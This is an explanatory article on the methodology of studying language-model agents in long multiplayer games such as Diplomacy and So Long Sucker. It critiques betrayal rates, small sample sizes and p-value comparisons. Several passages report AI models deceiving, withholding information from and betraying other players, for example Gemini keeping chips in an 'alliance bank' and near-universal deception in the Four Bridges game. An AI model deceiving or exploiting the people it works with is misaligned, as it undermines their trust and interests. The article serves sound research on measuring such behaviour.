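# Methodological problems in studying language-model agents in long multiplayer strategy games

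## What are these games, and how is a study of one run?

AI researchers and some hobbyists have language models play strategy games designed for groups of people. The games last many turns, and the players talk, form alliances and abandon them. A language-model agent in such a game is a language model (software of the kind behind ChatGPT) that receives the state of the game as text and returns messages and moves. Much of the interest is in how the models behave rather than in how well they play. For example, a model may promise to help a neighbour and then attack it, which looks like betrayal. People who expect AI systems to bargain with one another want to know which models do this and when.

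Much of this work uses Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Meta's system Cicero reached human level at it in 2022 by combining a language model with planning algorithms, after extensive training on human play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that lets any off-the-shelf language model play a full game without such training. The project became public in June 2025 as *AI Diplomacy*, a contest among 18 models that the newsletter publisher Every streamed live. Because its code and prompts are published, it is a good example for examining in detail how such a study is run.

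### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one country of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. A player's starting position is called their seat. Players draw their countries at random, and nothing after that depends on luck. Thirty-four provinces on the board contain a supply centre. Russia starts with four centres and every other country with three, which leaves 12 unowned. A country may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so centres are both the score and the means of capturing more. The first player to control 18 wins outright. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, also allows a draw shared by all survivors, and games that stop at an agreed turn or hour, when the player with the most centres wins.

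Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and each turn opens with negotiation. Players may say anything to anyone, privately or publicly, and may sign written agreements, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Then every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders at once, so no one can see beforehand whether an ally is about to attack.

Alliances matter because of how combat works. All units are equally strong, only one can stand in a province, and equal forces block each other, so a lone army cannot push out another lone army. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. In one of the rulebook's examples, a French army moves from Marseilles into Burgundy with support from another in Gascony, and the German army in Burgundy, outnumbered two to one, has to leave. The supporting unit may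 belong to a different country, and this support is the main help allies can offer each other. But a player who wants 18 centres will eventually have to take some from those allies.

Two rules matter when counting broken promises. First, a support order has to name the exact move it supports. If the ally's army goes somewhere else, the support fails, and the two players may have failed each other only through a misunderstanding. Second, mistakes stand, so a legal order written by accident takes effect, and a unit given an illegal order stays where it is. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia and then orders it to hold, which blocks the German army moving in from Berlin and the fleet coming up behind it. A Russian player who meant to leave but botched the order would have produced the same position.

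### Other long games, and matrix games

Researchers have used other games in the same way. So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three colleagues devised in 1950, is a four-player game with coloured chips. A player can hardly win it without making deals and eventually breaking one. Civilization is a series of computer games in which players build up rival states over hundreds of turns. The games differ (Civilization has chance events, and some editions lock a peace treaty in place for a number of turns), but all three have more than two players and many moves, with early choices shaping later ones, and their rules mostly do not enforce the agreements players make.

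A matrix game is much smaller: a game, played once or repeatedly, whose payoffs fit in a table. The best-known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the points, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so if both reason this way they get 1 each instead of 3. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did last time, so cooperating can score more than defecting. A researcher can describe the whole game to a model in a paragraph and run it thousands of times. Nobody can write out a table like this for Diplomacy, and running it even once takes a lot of software.

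### One turn through a harness

That software, called the harness, describes the board to the model, stores the model's memory, checks its moves and handles errors. Duffy and colleagues built theirs around an existing Diplomacy engine, a program that applies the rules and works out the combined result of a set of orders.

Researchers first have to turn the game map into text. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the first version gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models made more or less random moves, many of them illegal. Then Sam Paech, one of the collaborators, asked whether a person could play from that text, and the team rewrote it as plain summaries. In the finished harness, each unit has a short entry listing the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units, the nearest centres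 still to be captured and the path to each.

The sample entry that Duffy and colleagues print, for an Italian army in Venice, lists Tyrolia among those centres, although Tyrolia has none on the standard board. The error may be only in the illustration. But the model gets no other description of the board, so in live play an error like this would send an army toward a centre that does not exist.

The harness gives the model the board text along with its current goals, the orders from earlier turns, the private diary it has kept, and a label for each other country: Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally. The software scores these labels from −2 to 2. The model chooses the labels and can change them, and the game's rules don't use them.

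The seven models then negotiate, all writing at once, and each message goes either to a single player or to everyone. In their benchmark games Duffy and colleagues ran three rounds of messages per turn, while Every allowed each model up to five messages in a negotiation phase. The harness then asks each model to summarize what the players agreed, set out the orders it plans, note whether it intends to keep its agreements, and update its labels and goals. The preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of this request, which includes a warning that the model will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so anything it needs to remember must go into the summary. A model that leaves out a promise may well break it unintentionally.

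To collect orders, the harness gives the model a list of legal moves for its units, and the model answers in the game's notation, such as "A Par-Pic" for an army going from Paris to Picardy. The list omits support for other countries' units, so the model has to work out those orders from the map. Support, the most useful thing one ally can give another, is therefore harder to order than an attack.

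If a model takes longer than 30 seconds, or returns something unreadable or illegal, the harness tries again and then falls back on a default: the unit holds, or the model sends no message. In the benchmark games of Duffy and colleagues, the engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders, depending on the model. Once the orders are in, the engine resolves them all together, with no random element, and the next turn begins with new text. The benchmark games run from 1901 to 1925, which is 50 turns. With three rounds of messages and one set of orders per turn, seven models make 1,400 requests in a game, not counting summaries and retries, if none drops out early.

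### What a study records, and what it claims

At the end the researcher has the result, every message, every order and its outcome, the diaries, and the labels as they changed from turn to turn. Duffy and colleagues boil the result down to one number:

Game Score = *Y*<sub>alive</sub> + *SC* + (*Y*<sub>max</sub> − *Y*<sub>win</sub>, if the model won)

*Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year a player is eliminated, or the last year of the game for a surviving player. *SC* is the number of centres the player holds at that point, and the last term rewards an early win. The published averages, roughly 29 to 41, imply that years are counted from 1900. A player who survives to 1925 with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37, a player who wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, and a player eliminated in 1908 scores 8. The formula doesn't measure alliances, so any claim about them has to come from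 the other records.

Some of these claims combine the result with an impression of how the winner played. After its contest, for example, Every wrote that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray, and that Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. Other claims rest on the messages alone. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) applies a list of tactics to what players write and compares models with people. Part of its stated reason is that earlier work had looked mostly at how games end. The labels also support claims about a model's standing with other players. Duffy and colleagues, for instance, compare how the other players rate a model as its army grows.

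Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models broke their promises, using eight games for each model. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises in a model's messages, and a second copy judged whether the model's next orders kept them. On average, the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal rate, but promise-breaking rate is a safer name because the count includes any failure to do what the model had said it would do, even by mistake. Betrayal means breaking a promise on purpose, and the only direct record of a model's intentions is what it wrote in its diary and summaries.

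### From a few games to a number

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate. If the study measures how often a model breaks its promises, the estimand must specify which seats the model plays, against whom, and under what rules. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, the model under test always plays France, against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small, until 1925, so the estimand is an average over games of that kind. An average over all seven seats and a mixed field of opponents is a different estimand and may have a different value, which researchers can't estimate by running more games as France.

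Even with the estimand fixed, one game settles little. The board has no dice, but language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same seven models in the same seats produce a different game each time. Take an invented model that plays eight games and breaks 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 80 per cent of its promises in them. The mean is 45 per cent. (The example has one figure per game because promises within a game are not independent of each other: they come out of the same war with the same neighbours.)

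The variance measures how much results vary between games. It is the sum of each game's squared distance from the mean, divided by one less than the number of games, which gives 2,450 / 7 = 350. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 19 percentage points, a typical distance between one game and the mean.

The standard error measures how far the mean of eight such games typically falls from the true value. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games, here 18.7 / √8 ≈ 6.6 points. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many games.

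With eight games, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either side of the mean, which here gives a range of 29 to 61 per cent. If many researchers repeated the study and each calculated an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value, provided the results of the games roughly follow a bell curve. The interval here is too wide to show whether the model keeps its word more often than not.

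Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a second model also plays eight games, and its true rate of broken promises is 35 per cent against the first model's 45, with the same scatter. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(350/8 + 350/8) ≈ 9.4 points. The usual test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference, finds a difference only if the observed means are at least about 20 points apart. Since the true difference is 10 points, the study's power is only about 17 per cent. To reach the conventional target of 80 per cent, each model would have to play about 56 games.

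## What do long multiplayer games show that matrix games miss?

At 1,400 requests a game, 56 games of Diplomacy take about 78,000 requests to a language model, enough for 39,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reason to choose Diplomacy anyway is that a payoff table leaves out much of what makes alliances interesting, though researchers can add some of it to a small game with few extra requests.

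### What the table leaves out

Players can ally against another player only when there are at least three of them. Suppose that in Diplomacy an English fleet holds Belgium, a French army is in Burgundy and a German army is in the Ruhr. Neither army can push out the fleet alone. France and Germany can do it together, but only one of them gets Belgium, and England can try to win over either of them. Any two of the three can combine against the third, so choosing an ally also means choosing whom to exclude. A payoff table can include a third player, but its designer has to fix in advance what each pair gains by combining.

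In a game with several players, the weaker ones also have a reason to attack the leader. In Diplomacy, a country with 15 centres is three short of winning, and everyone else loses if it gets there. A model that breaks a promise to the leader at that point may simply be playing well. This affects betrayal statistics, because a strong model leads more often and so gives its allies more reasons to turn on it.

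Players in long games can eliminate each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner can always punish a defection in the next round, but a Diplomacy player who destroys an ally has nothing more to fear from it. The threat of revenge shrinks as an ally weakens, so a model that is loyal to strong neighbours may still eliminate a weak one.

In Diplomacy, the gain from a betrayal also depends on its timing, because the units move. Defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 5 points whether it happens in the first round or the tenth. Suppose France and England agree to stay out of the English Channel. If France sends a fleet there in 1901, England's fleets are still near home and can defend London. If France waits until those fleets are fighting Russia off Norway, London is open. A model may therefore keep a promise for years only because it wouldn't yet gain from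 breaking it. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of human Diplomacy players, found that sudden shifts in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness and structured argument between two allies signalled an imminent betrayal. A program that used these cues anticipated betrayals better than the players did.

The reward for breaking a promise also grows during a long game. In Diplomacy, capturing one more supply centre gives a country with four centres another army, but it wins the game for a country with 17. A model that keeps its agreements while little is at stake may break them when doing so would win the game, and a matrix game with fixed payoffs can't test this.

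Promises are the easiest feature to add to a small game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has models publicly announce their move before making it, which separates honest play from profitable promise-breaking. But an announcement of A or B can't include a condition, such as "I'll stay out of Burgundy while you're busy in the east", and the model can't stay silent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, let agents talk freely in a simulation about gathering resources. In 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds in which an agent had planned to deceive, it withheld information instead of sending a deceptive message. *Among Us* (2025), which uses the video game of that name, similarly criticises tests that look for one false statement or offer a binary choice.

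Long games test memory as well as loyalty. Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma leave a history of 20 choices, which fits on one line of a prompt. In Diplomacy, the model has to preserve a promise that France made in 1902 about 1905 through several game years of its own summaries.

The last difference is the number of possible moves. In Diplomacy, an army in Paris can hold or move to any of four neighbouring provinces. Ten units with five options each have 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 million, combinations, before counting support orders. France can promise to stay out of Burgundy, keep that promise, but support a German army into it. The researcher then has to decide whether that was a betrayal, which is never in question when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". Having so many possible moves also rewards skill at planning. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*,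 argue that this skill matters more in Diplomacy than skill at coordinating with others, and they built a simpler game for that reason.

### What the table makes possible

In a matrix game, researchers can work out what good play looks like. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone, and in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models defect in social dilemmas almost every time, which clearly suggests that they follow the incentives when nothing is added to encourage cooperation. Researchers can then add repetition, reputation or contracts and measure what each one changes. But nobody has worked out the equilibria of Diplomacy, so a researcher who sees France attack England often can't tell whether the attack is shrewd or a blunder.

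In matrix games, researchers also control the payoffs exactly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same positive number, which keeps the incentives in the same order, and tests ten scales in five languages. If changing only the scale or the language changes a model's cooperation rate, the rate from a single payoff table is not a stable trait of the model. Researchers cannot double every stake in Diplomacy without changing the rest of the game.

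The third advantage is that the games are easy to repeat many times. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small open models on four games with different incentives, each framed in six stories, such as a business deal or a team project. Half of the pairs could send each other one sentence before every round. For each combination of model, game and story, 100 pairs played ten rounds with messages and another 100 played without, for a total of 19,200 pairs. Without messages, agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 per cent with messages. The drop was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations, after correction for multiple tests. In five combinations, all with social or team stories, agents switched more often with messages.

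One of the four games, Harmony, shows why it helps to know the incentives. An agent there earns more by choosing A whatever its partner does. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 still switched between A and B 99.8 per cent of the time and lost points by doing so, so strategy can't explain the switching. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would fit the pattern, though they didn't test this. In Diplomacy, researchers might have mistaken the same habit for a series of betrayals and reconciliations.

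Lorè and colleagues also ran matched replays, in which they took stored histories, changed the partner's last move and the latest message separately, and recalculated each model's next choice. Compared with a friendly message, a selfish one made Gemma 2 about 12 percentage points more likely to switch if its partner had just chosen A, and about 24 points less likely if its partner had just chosen B. Averaging the two cases would have hidden most of this effect. All four models are small and date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and to longer or richer games.

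Using small games doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release after a check against the raw responses from 1,855 games. The software had recorded default values as models' choices, one measure used the wrong equilibrium, and a striking result about framing came from a zero that the analysis code had filled in.

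### So Long Sucker: does the winner change with the length of the game?

If small games miss something important, the same models should behave or perform differently in longer games. A project published by the research group Apart Research tested this in January 2026 with the game So Long Sucker. Players take turns adding a chip to a pile, and a chip that matches the colour of the one below it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips needs a donation from another player to stay in, and the last player left wins. *So Long Sucker* (2024), a paper on the game's final stages, notes that a player can win without holding any chips.

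Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played 146 games against each other, starting with three, five or seven chips each. A three-chip game lasted about 17 turns and a seven-chip game about 54. Only some games allowed conversation. The project's first article, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reported that GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of the three-chip games and 10 per cent of the seven-chip games, while Gemini won 9 per cent and 90 per cent. It concluded that simple tests hide the risk of manipulation, because Gemini's deception helps it win only in longer games.

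The number of games behind each percentage has to be worked out. The results page, Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, gives win rates for the silent three-chip games of 67.4, 18.6, 9.3 and 4.7 per cent, which are 29, 8, 4 and 2 wins out of 43. The other percentages fit 43 talking games with three chips, 20 games of each type with five chips and 10 of each type with seven. These add up to 146, the published total. On that reconstruction, the wins were:

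| Version | Games | Gemini | GPT-OSS | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips, silent | 43 | 4 | 29 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 chips, talking | 43 | 15 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 chips, silent | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 chips, talking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The famous figures compare the first row with the last, so the number of chips and the permission to talk both changed. Comparing silent games only with silent games, and talking games only with talking games, gives a weaker result. Gemini's rise holds up in both versions. If its true win rate were the same at both lengths, a gap as large as the one in the silent games would occur about twice in 10,000 tries, and the gap in the talking games about three times in 1,000 (by Fisher's exact test). GPT-OSS's fall holds up in the silent games, where it would occur by chance about one time in 100. In the talking games, GPT-OSS went from 14 wins in 43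 to one in 10, which would occur by chance about one time in four. It also had no lead to lose in the short talking games, where Gemini won 15.

The table also undermines the explanation, because talking seems to have helped Gemini most clearly in the short games, which supposedly hide that effect. Gemini won four short games without talk and 15 with it. In the long games, it won seven of ten without talk and nine of ten with it, a difference well within chance.

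A simpler explanation is that players who lose track of the board do worse in long games. In the discussion of *So Long Sucker*, the LessWrong post announcing the results, one reader who had played against Kimi reported that it kept inventing who held which chips, and the project's author agreed that it struggled with this. Another reader objected that the rules may require betrayal without requiring deception. A player could openly offer a deal and state the probability of breaking it.

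The project also ran 16 games in which four copies of Gemini played each other. In the mixed games, Gemini had offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. The phrase appeared 23 times in those games and never in self-play, where the copies talked about taking turns in a "rotation" and used that word 377 times. The first article concluded that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. That is possible, and the change in vocabulary is large, but each copy reads the others' messages and may repeat their words, so the 377 mentions are not 377 separate decisions to cooperate. The absence of the alliance bank is even weaker evidence, because a scheme that appeared in one game in ten would be missing from all 16 games about 19 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>16</sup>). The article also cites even win rates of about 25 per cent each, but four copies of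 one model have to average 25 per cent however they behave.

### Games in between

Researchers can keep several players and free conversation while shortening the game enough to run it hundreds of times. O'Neill and colleagues built such a game, based on the board game Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions and sees only the territory near its own. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but the rules don't enforce any agreements made there.

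The researchers then changed one thing at a time, starting every version from the same 162 positions. An ordinary agent won 36 of its 162 games (22.2 per cent). An agent that could neither start nor receive negotiations won 20 (12.3 per cent), and an agent whose prompt told it to deal with only one opponent won 27 (16.7 per cent). A rough calculation that treats the games as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first about one time in 50, and one as large as the second about one time in five. A test that pairs games by starting position could be more sensitive. The first result shows only how an agent does when it alone cannot negotiate, because the other three players could still talk to each other.

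*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a still shorter game. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that kills. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that enters the deadly room loses a point. One agent secretly learns which room is deadly. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have 35 seconds to vote. The informed agent can warn the others and still aim for a food room of its own, so it doesn't need to deceive anyone to get the top score.

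Each of eight models is the informed agent in 49 runs per version and meets every other model equally often, so differences between models can't come from one having easier opponents. The share of runs in which the informed agent deceived the others, which includes keeping quiet, ranged from 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 95 per cent intervals for those extremes (2 to 17 per cent, and 93 to 100) are far apart. When Casey and colleagues changed the prompt slightly to tell all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models.

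This short game leaves out the history between players, so no player has kept a promise for ten turns or can take revenge.

### Does behaviour carry over?

A model's behaviour in one small game doesn't predict its behaviour in another very well, so it would be surprising if either predicted how the model plays Diplomacy. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that the same model departed from its public announcements between 0 and 98.6 per cent of the time, depending on which of six small games it was playing. There is some evidence that models have consistent styles across games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scored ten models on traits such as appetite for risk in five small games, and found that two dimensions, which it interprets as competitiveness and trust, account for 69 per cent of the differences between models. But with only ten models, two dimensions would account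 for a fair share of the differences even if the scores were unrelated.

A direct test would have the same models play a set of matrix games and a long game, then check whether the models that break promises more often in one also do so in the other. It would need many models as well as many games. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and noise in the promise-breaking rates from the long game would lower the measured correlation.

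Results may not even carry over to the same game with different opponents. After the first So Long Sucker study, the project opened its game to the public, and 605 people each finished a game against three models. The people won 88.4 per cent of these games, according to a longer version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. Gemini 3 Flash had won 70 per cent of the long silent games against other models, but it won only 3.7 per cent against people. The three models in each game shared the remaining 11.6 per cent of wins, so Gemini did about as well as the average model. Only a tenth of the sessions were finished, so the people who finished may not be typical, though according to the article hardly anyone quit after being eliminated.

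Conduct outside games is harder to check, but Casey and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B with two methods that other researchers had developed for general tests of honesty. One adds a signal associated with honesty to the model's internal activity as it runs, and the other trains the model to give honest answers under pressure. In Four Bridges, the first cut deception to 0 per cent and the second to 6 per cent, so deception in the game probably has something in common with dishonesty elsewhere. The results don't show that the models that deceive most in the game will deceive most at work.

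The model may also be playing a part. Language models' training text almost certainly includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Diplomacy, and Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, much as poker players expect bluffs. A model that betrays an ally may be doing what Diplomacy players typically do. Lorè and colleagues left the names of their games out of the prompts, but a model could still recognize a famous payoff table. Newly invented games are harder to recognize, although a model may well realize that it is playing a game. For this reason, it is risky to treat a betrayal in Diplomacy as a sign of bad character. The behaviour is still relevant, since businesses that deploy agents also give them roles to play.

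The evidence on role-playing is mixed. In the simulation of Shi and colleagues, whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy, agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages more often (28.7 per cent) than agents with competing goals (21.7 per cent). A model playing a ruthless competitor should have done the reverse. But in Four Bridges, when Casey and colleagues added a sentence telling the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal, only one of the eight models changed its behaviour much, as one would expect if the models treated the room as a place to lose a point in a game. Researchers could test this by keeping the same choices and changing the story, so that the four agents are buyers choosing among four suppliers and one buyer knows which supplier is about to go bankrupt.

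## How much can be learned from a few games?

One game of Diplomacy doesn't measure a model's conduct reliably enough to check whether it matches the model's conduct in small games. A finished game contains hundreds of orders and messages, but a few early events shape most of them, so for many questions a whole game counts for little more than one observation.

### Why one long game is close to one observation

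Suppose France tries to move an army into Spain in the fall of 1901, but the model keeps writing the order in a form the harness can't read, so the army stays put. France misses a supply centre and starts 1902 with one unit fewer than it would have had. Germany notices the gap and attacks. From then on France writes mostly pleas for help, and it breaks some promises because it no longer has the units to keep them. In another run with the same seven models, the order goes through and France spends the same years expanding. The two games differ in hundreds of messages and orders, and all those differences result from one formatting error.

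The seven players' results in a game also depend on each other. Once players have taken all 34 centres, every centre France gains is one that another country loses, and only one player can win outright. If seven equally good players always play until somebody wins, each wins a seventh of the games, and the correlation between any two players' results is −1/6. The variance of the difference between two models' win rates in the same games is then about 17 per cent larger than it would be if their results were independent.

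Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, had an average score of 25.8 per cent over 40 games, more than double the 12.4 per cent of its human opponents. If the scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, as these figures suggest, the second number follows from the first, because the six opponents share the remaining 74.2 per cent and average 12.4 per cent each. The more useful comparison is with 14.3 per cent, an equal share for seven players.

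Measures of conduct can rise or fall together across the players in a game. In a seven-player game, after one player breaks a promise, its neighbours may stop trusting anybody and break promises too, so all seven promise-breaking rates rise. A researcher who treats the seven rates as independent observations will overestimate the precision of their average.

### The AI Diplomacy benchmark

Duffy and colleagues tried to limit this noise by fixing whatever they could. Every focal model plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a weak opponent, with 1925 as the final year. The prompts contain minimal instructions to avoid pushing the models toward a style of play.

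Under the Game Score, a player who doesn't win can score at most 42 (25 for surviving to 1925, plus 17 centres), and a winner scores at least 43. The appendix to the 2025 preprint gives the averages for 12 models, none of them still current. The last column below is calculated from the ± figures.

| Model | Average score | ± | Standard deviation of one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
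| Kimi K2 | 40.6 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Command A | 32.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The ± could be the standard deviation of the 20 scores, the standard error of their average, or half the width of a 95 per cent interval. In the same paper, Duffy and colleagues report that o3 led Kimi K2 by 0.65 points in this benchmark, with p = 0.79, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise 79 per cent of the time if there were really no difference. That p-value matches the ± figures if they are half-widths of 95 per cent intervals. It would be about 0.55 if they were standard deviations and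 about 0.89 if they were standard errors.

On that reading, o3's standard error is 3.1 / 1.96 ≈ 1.6 points, and the standard deviation of a single game is 1.6 × √20 ≈ 7 points. For Kimi K2, the standard deviation is about 8 points. The published version of Duffy and colleagues' paper links to a dataset of results, so other researchers could check this against the individual games.

Scores vary much more from game to game for the top models than for the bottom ones. Gemma's average is what a survivor with four or five centres would score, and France starts with three, so not much happened in most of its games. The leaders' averages include both outright wins and games in which France fell short, and an early win can score ten points more than a late one. The benchmark is therefore noisiest for the strongest models, the ones people most want to rank.

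With 20 games each and a standard deviation of 7.5, the difference between two models has to be nearly 5 points to be statistically significant. The top six models are only 3.1 points apart. Six equally good models with these standard errors would typically show a gap of about 3.8 points between the best and worst averages by chance. The order of the top six is therefore close to meaningless. The table does show that all six did better than the bottom five, with Qwen3 235B in between.

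Duffy and colleagues also found that their scores correlate at 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers, and took this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. The 12 rows of the table reproduce that correlation. But with only 12 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89, which covers anything from a slight relationship to a very close one. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena score of the 12 but finished sixth.

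An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two models requires roughly 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)² games for each model. If two leading models are truly 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 7.5, each needs 15.7 × (7.5 / 2)² ≈ 220 games. For a 5-point difference, each needs about 35. These figures are rough because 20 games give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. An observed 7.5 is consistent with a true value from about 5.7 to 11, so the 220 games could be anywhere from about 130 to 470.

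Having too few games also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 20 games per model, a true difference of 2 points has only about a 13 per cent chance of producing a significant result. To be significant, the observed difference must reach nearly 5 points, more than double the true one. A reader who sees only the significant comparisons from small studies will therefore overestimate how much models differ.

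Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals overlap and suggest running more games or continuing each game past 1925. More games would reliably narrow the intervals. Longer games may not help, because they give better models more time to pull ahead but also give the effects of early accidents more time to grow.

### Does negotiation hold o3 back?

In the benchmark, the other players kept rating o3 fairly well even when it had a large army, but they rated Kimi K2 much worse. Duffy and colleagues guessed that good relations might slow a model down by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. To test this, they ran the benchmark again with o3 and Kimi K2, this time without negotiation. Each model played France in separate games, and the comparison is between their averages. o3 led by 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points with it (p = 0.79).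 They concluded that o3 plays significantly better than Kimi K2 "when unconstrained by negotiated obligations".

That conclusion requires the two leads to differ. Neither p-value tests this, but the published figures are enough to do so. A p-value of 0.021 means that the 3.1-point lead is 2.31 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is 3.1 / 2.31 ≈ 1.34 points. A p-value of 0.79 means that the 0.65-point lead is 0.266 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is 0.65 / 0.266 ≈ 2.44 points. The leads differ by 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(1.34² + 2.44²) ≈ 2.8 points. The difference is therefore less than one standard error from zero, and its p-value is about 0.4. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −3 to 8 points, so negotiation may have increased o3's lead by 3 points or cut it by 8.

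This mistake is common enough that Gelman and Stern (2006) titled an article *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They argue that the problem goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 5 per cent threshold, because even a large difference between p-values can come from results that don't differ significantly. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, illustrates this with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most people would call no evidence and strong evidence. These p-values correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between the results would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

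Assuming 20 games per model in both versions, the recovered standard errors imply that the scores of single games vary by about 8 points with negotiation and about 4 without it, so a lead of a given size is harder to detect with negotiation. If o3 were truly 3.1 points better in both versions, its lead would still fail to reach significance in about three out of four experiments with negotiation. Finding a significant lead in only one version is therefore quite likely even if negotiation makes no difference to o3's lead.

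Testing for an effect of the observed size would take about 200 games in each of the four combinations of model and version. Even then, turning negotiation off changes the players' obligations and also removes the messages from the prompt. Duffy and colleagues found in a separate test that orders succeed less often when the prompt contains more information. If Kimi K2 and o3 differ in how well they handle long prompts, removing the messages could by itself change the gap between them.

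### Why thousands of messages don't help much

Researchers can get far more data from each game by counting promises, messages or moves instead of final scores. But promises in the same game are not independent, so each additional one adds less information than a promise from a new game would.

The standard measure of this is the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). It is the share of all the variation that lies between games rather than within them. If promises from one game are no more alike than promises from different games, ρ is 0. If a model keeps every promise in some games and breaks every promise in others, ρ is 1. With *m* promises per game, the dependence inflates the variance of the average by the design effect:

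Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and a researcher records 100 promises in each of eight games, the number of games per model in Duffy and colleagues' promise counts. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 800 promises are worth 800 / 10.9 ≈ 73 independent ones. Recording 1,000 promises per game would raise this only to about 79, and no number of promises from eight games could raise it above 8 / 0.1 = 80. Playing eight more games with 100 promises each would raise it to about 147.

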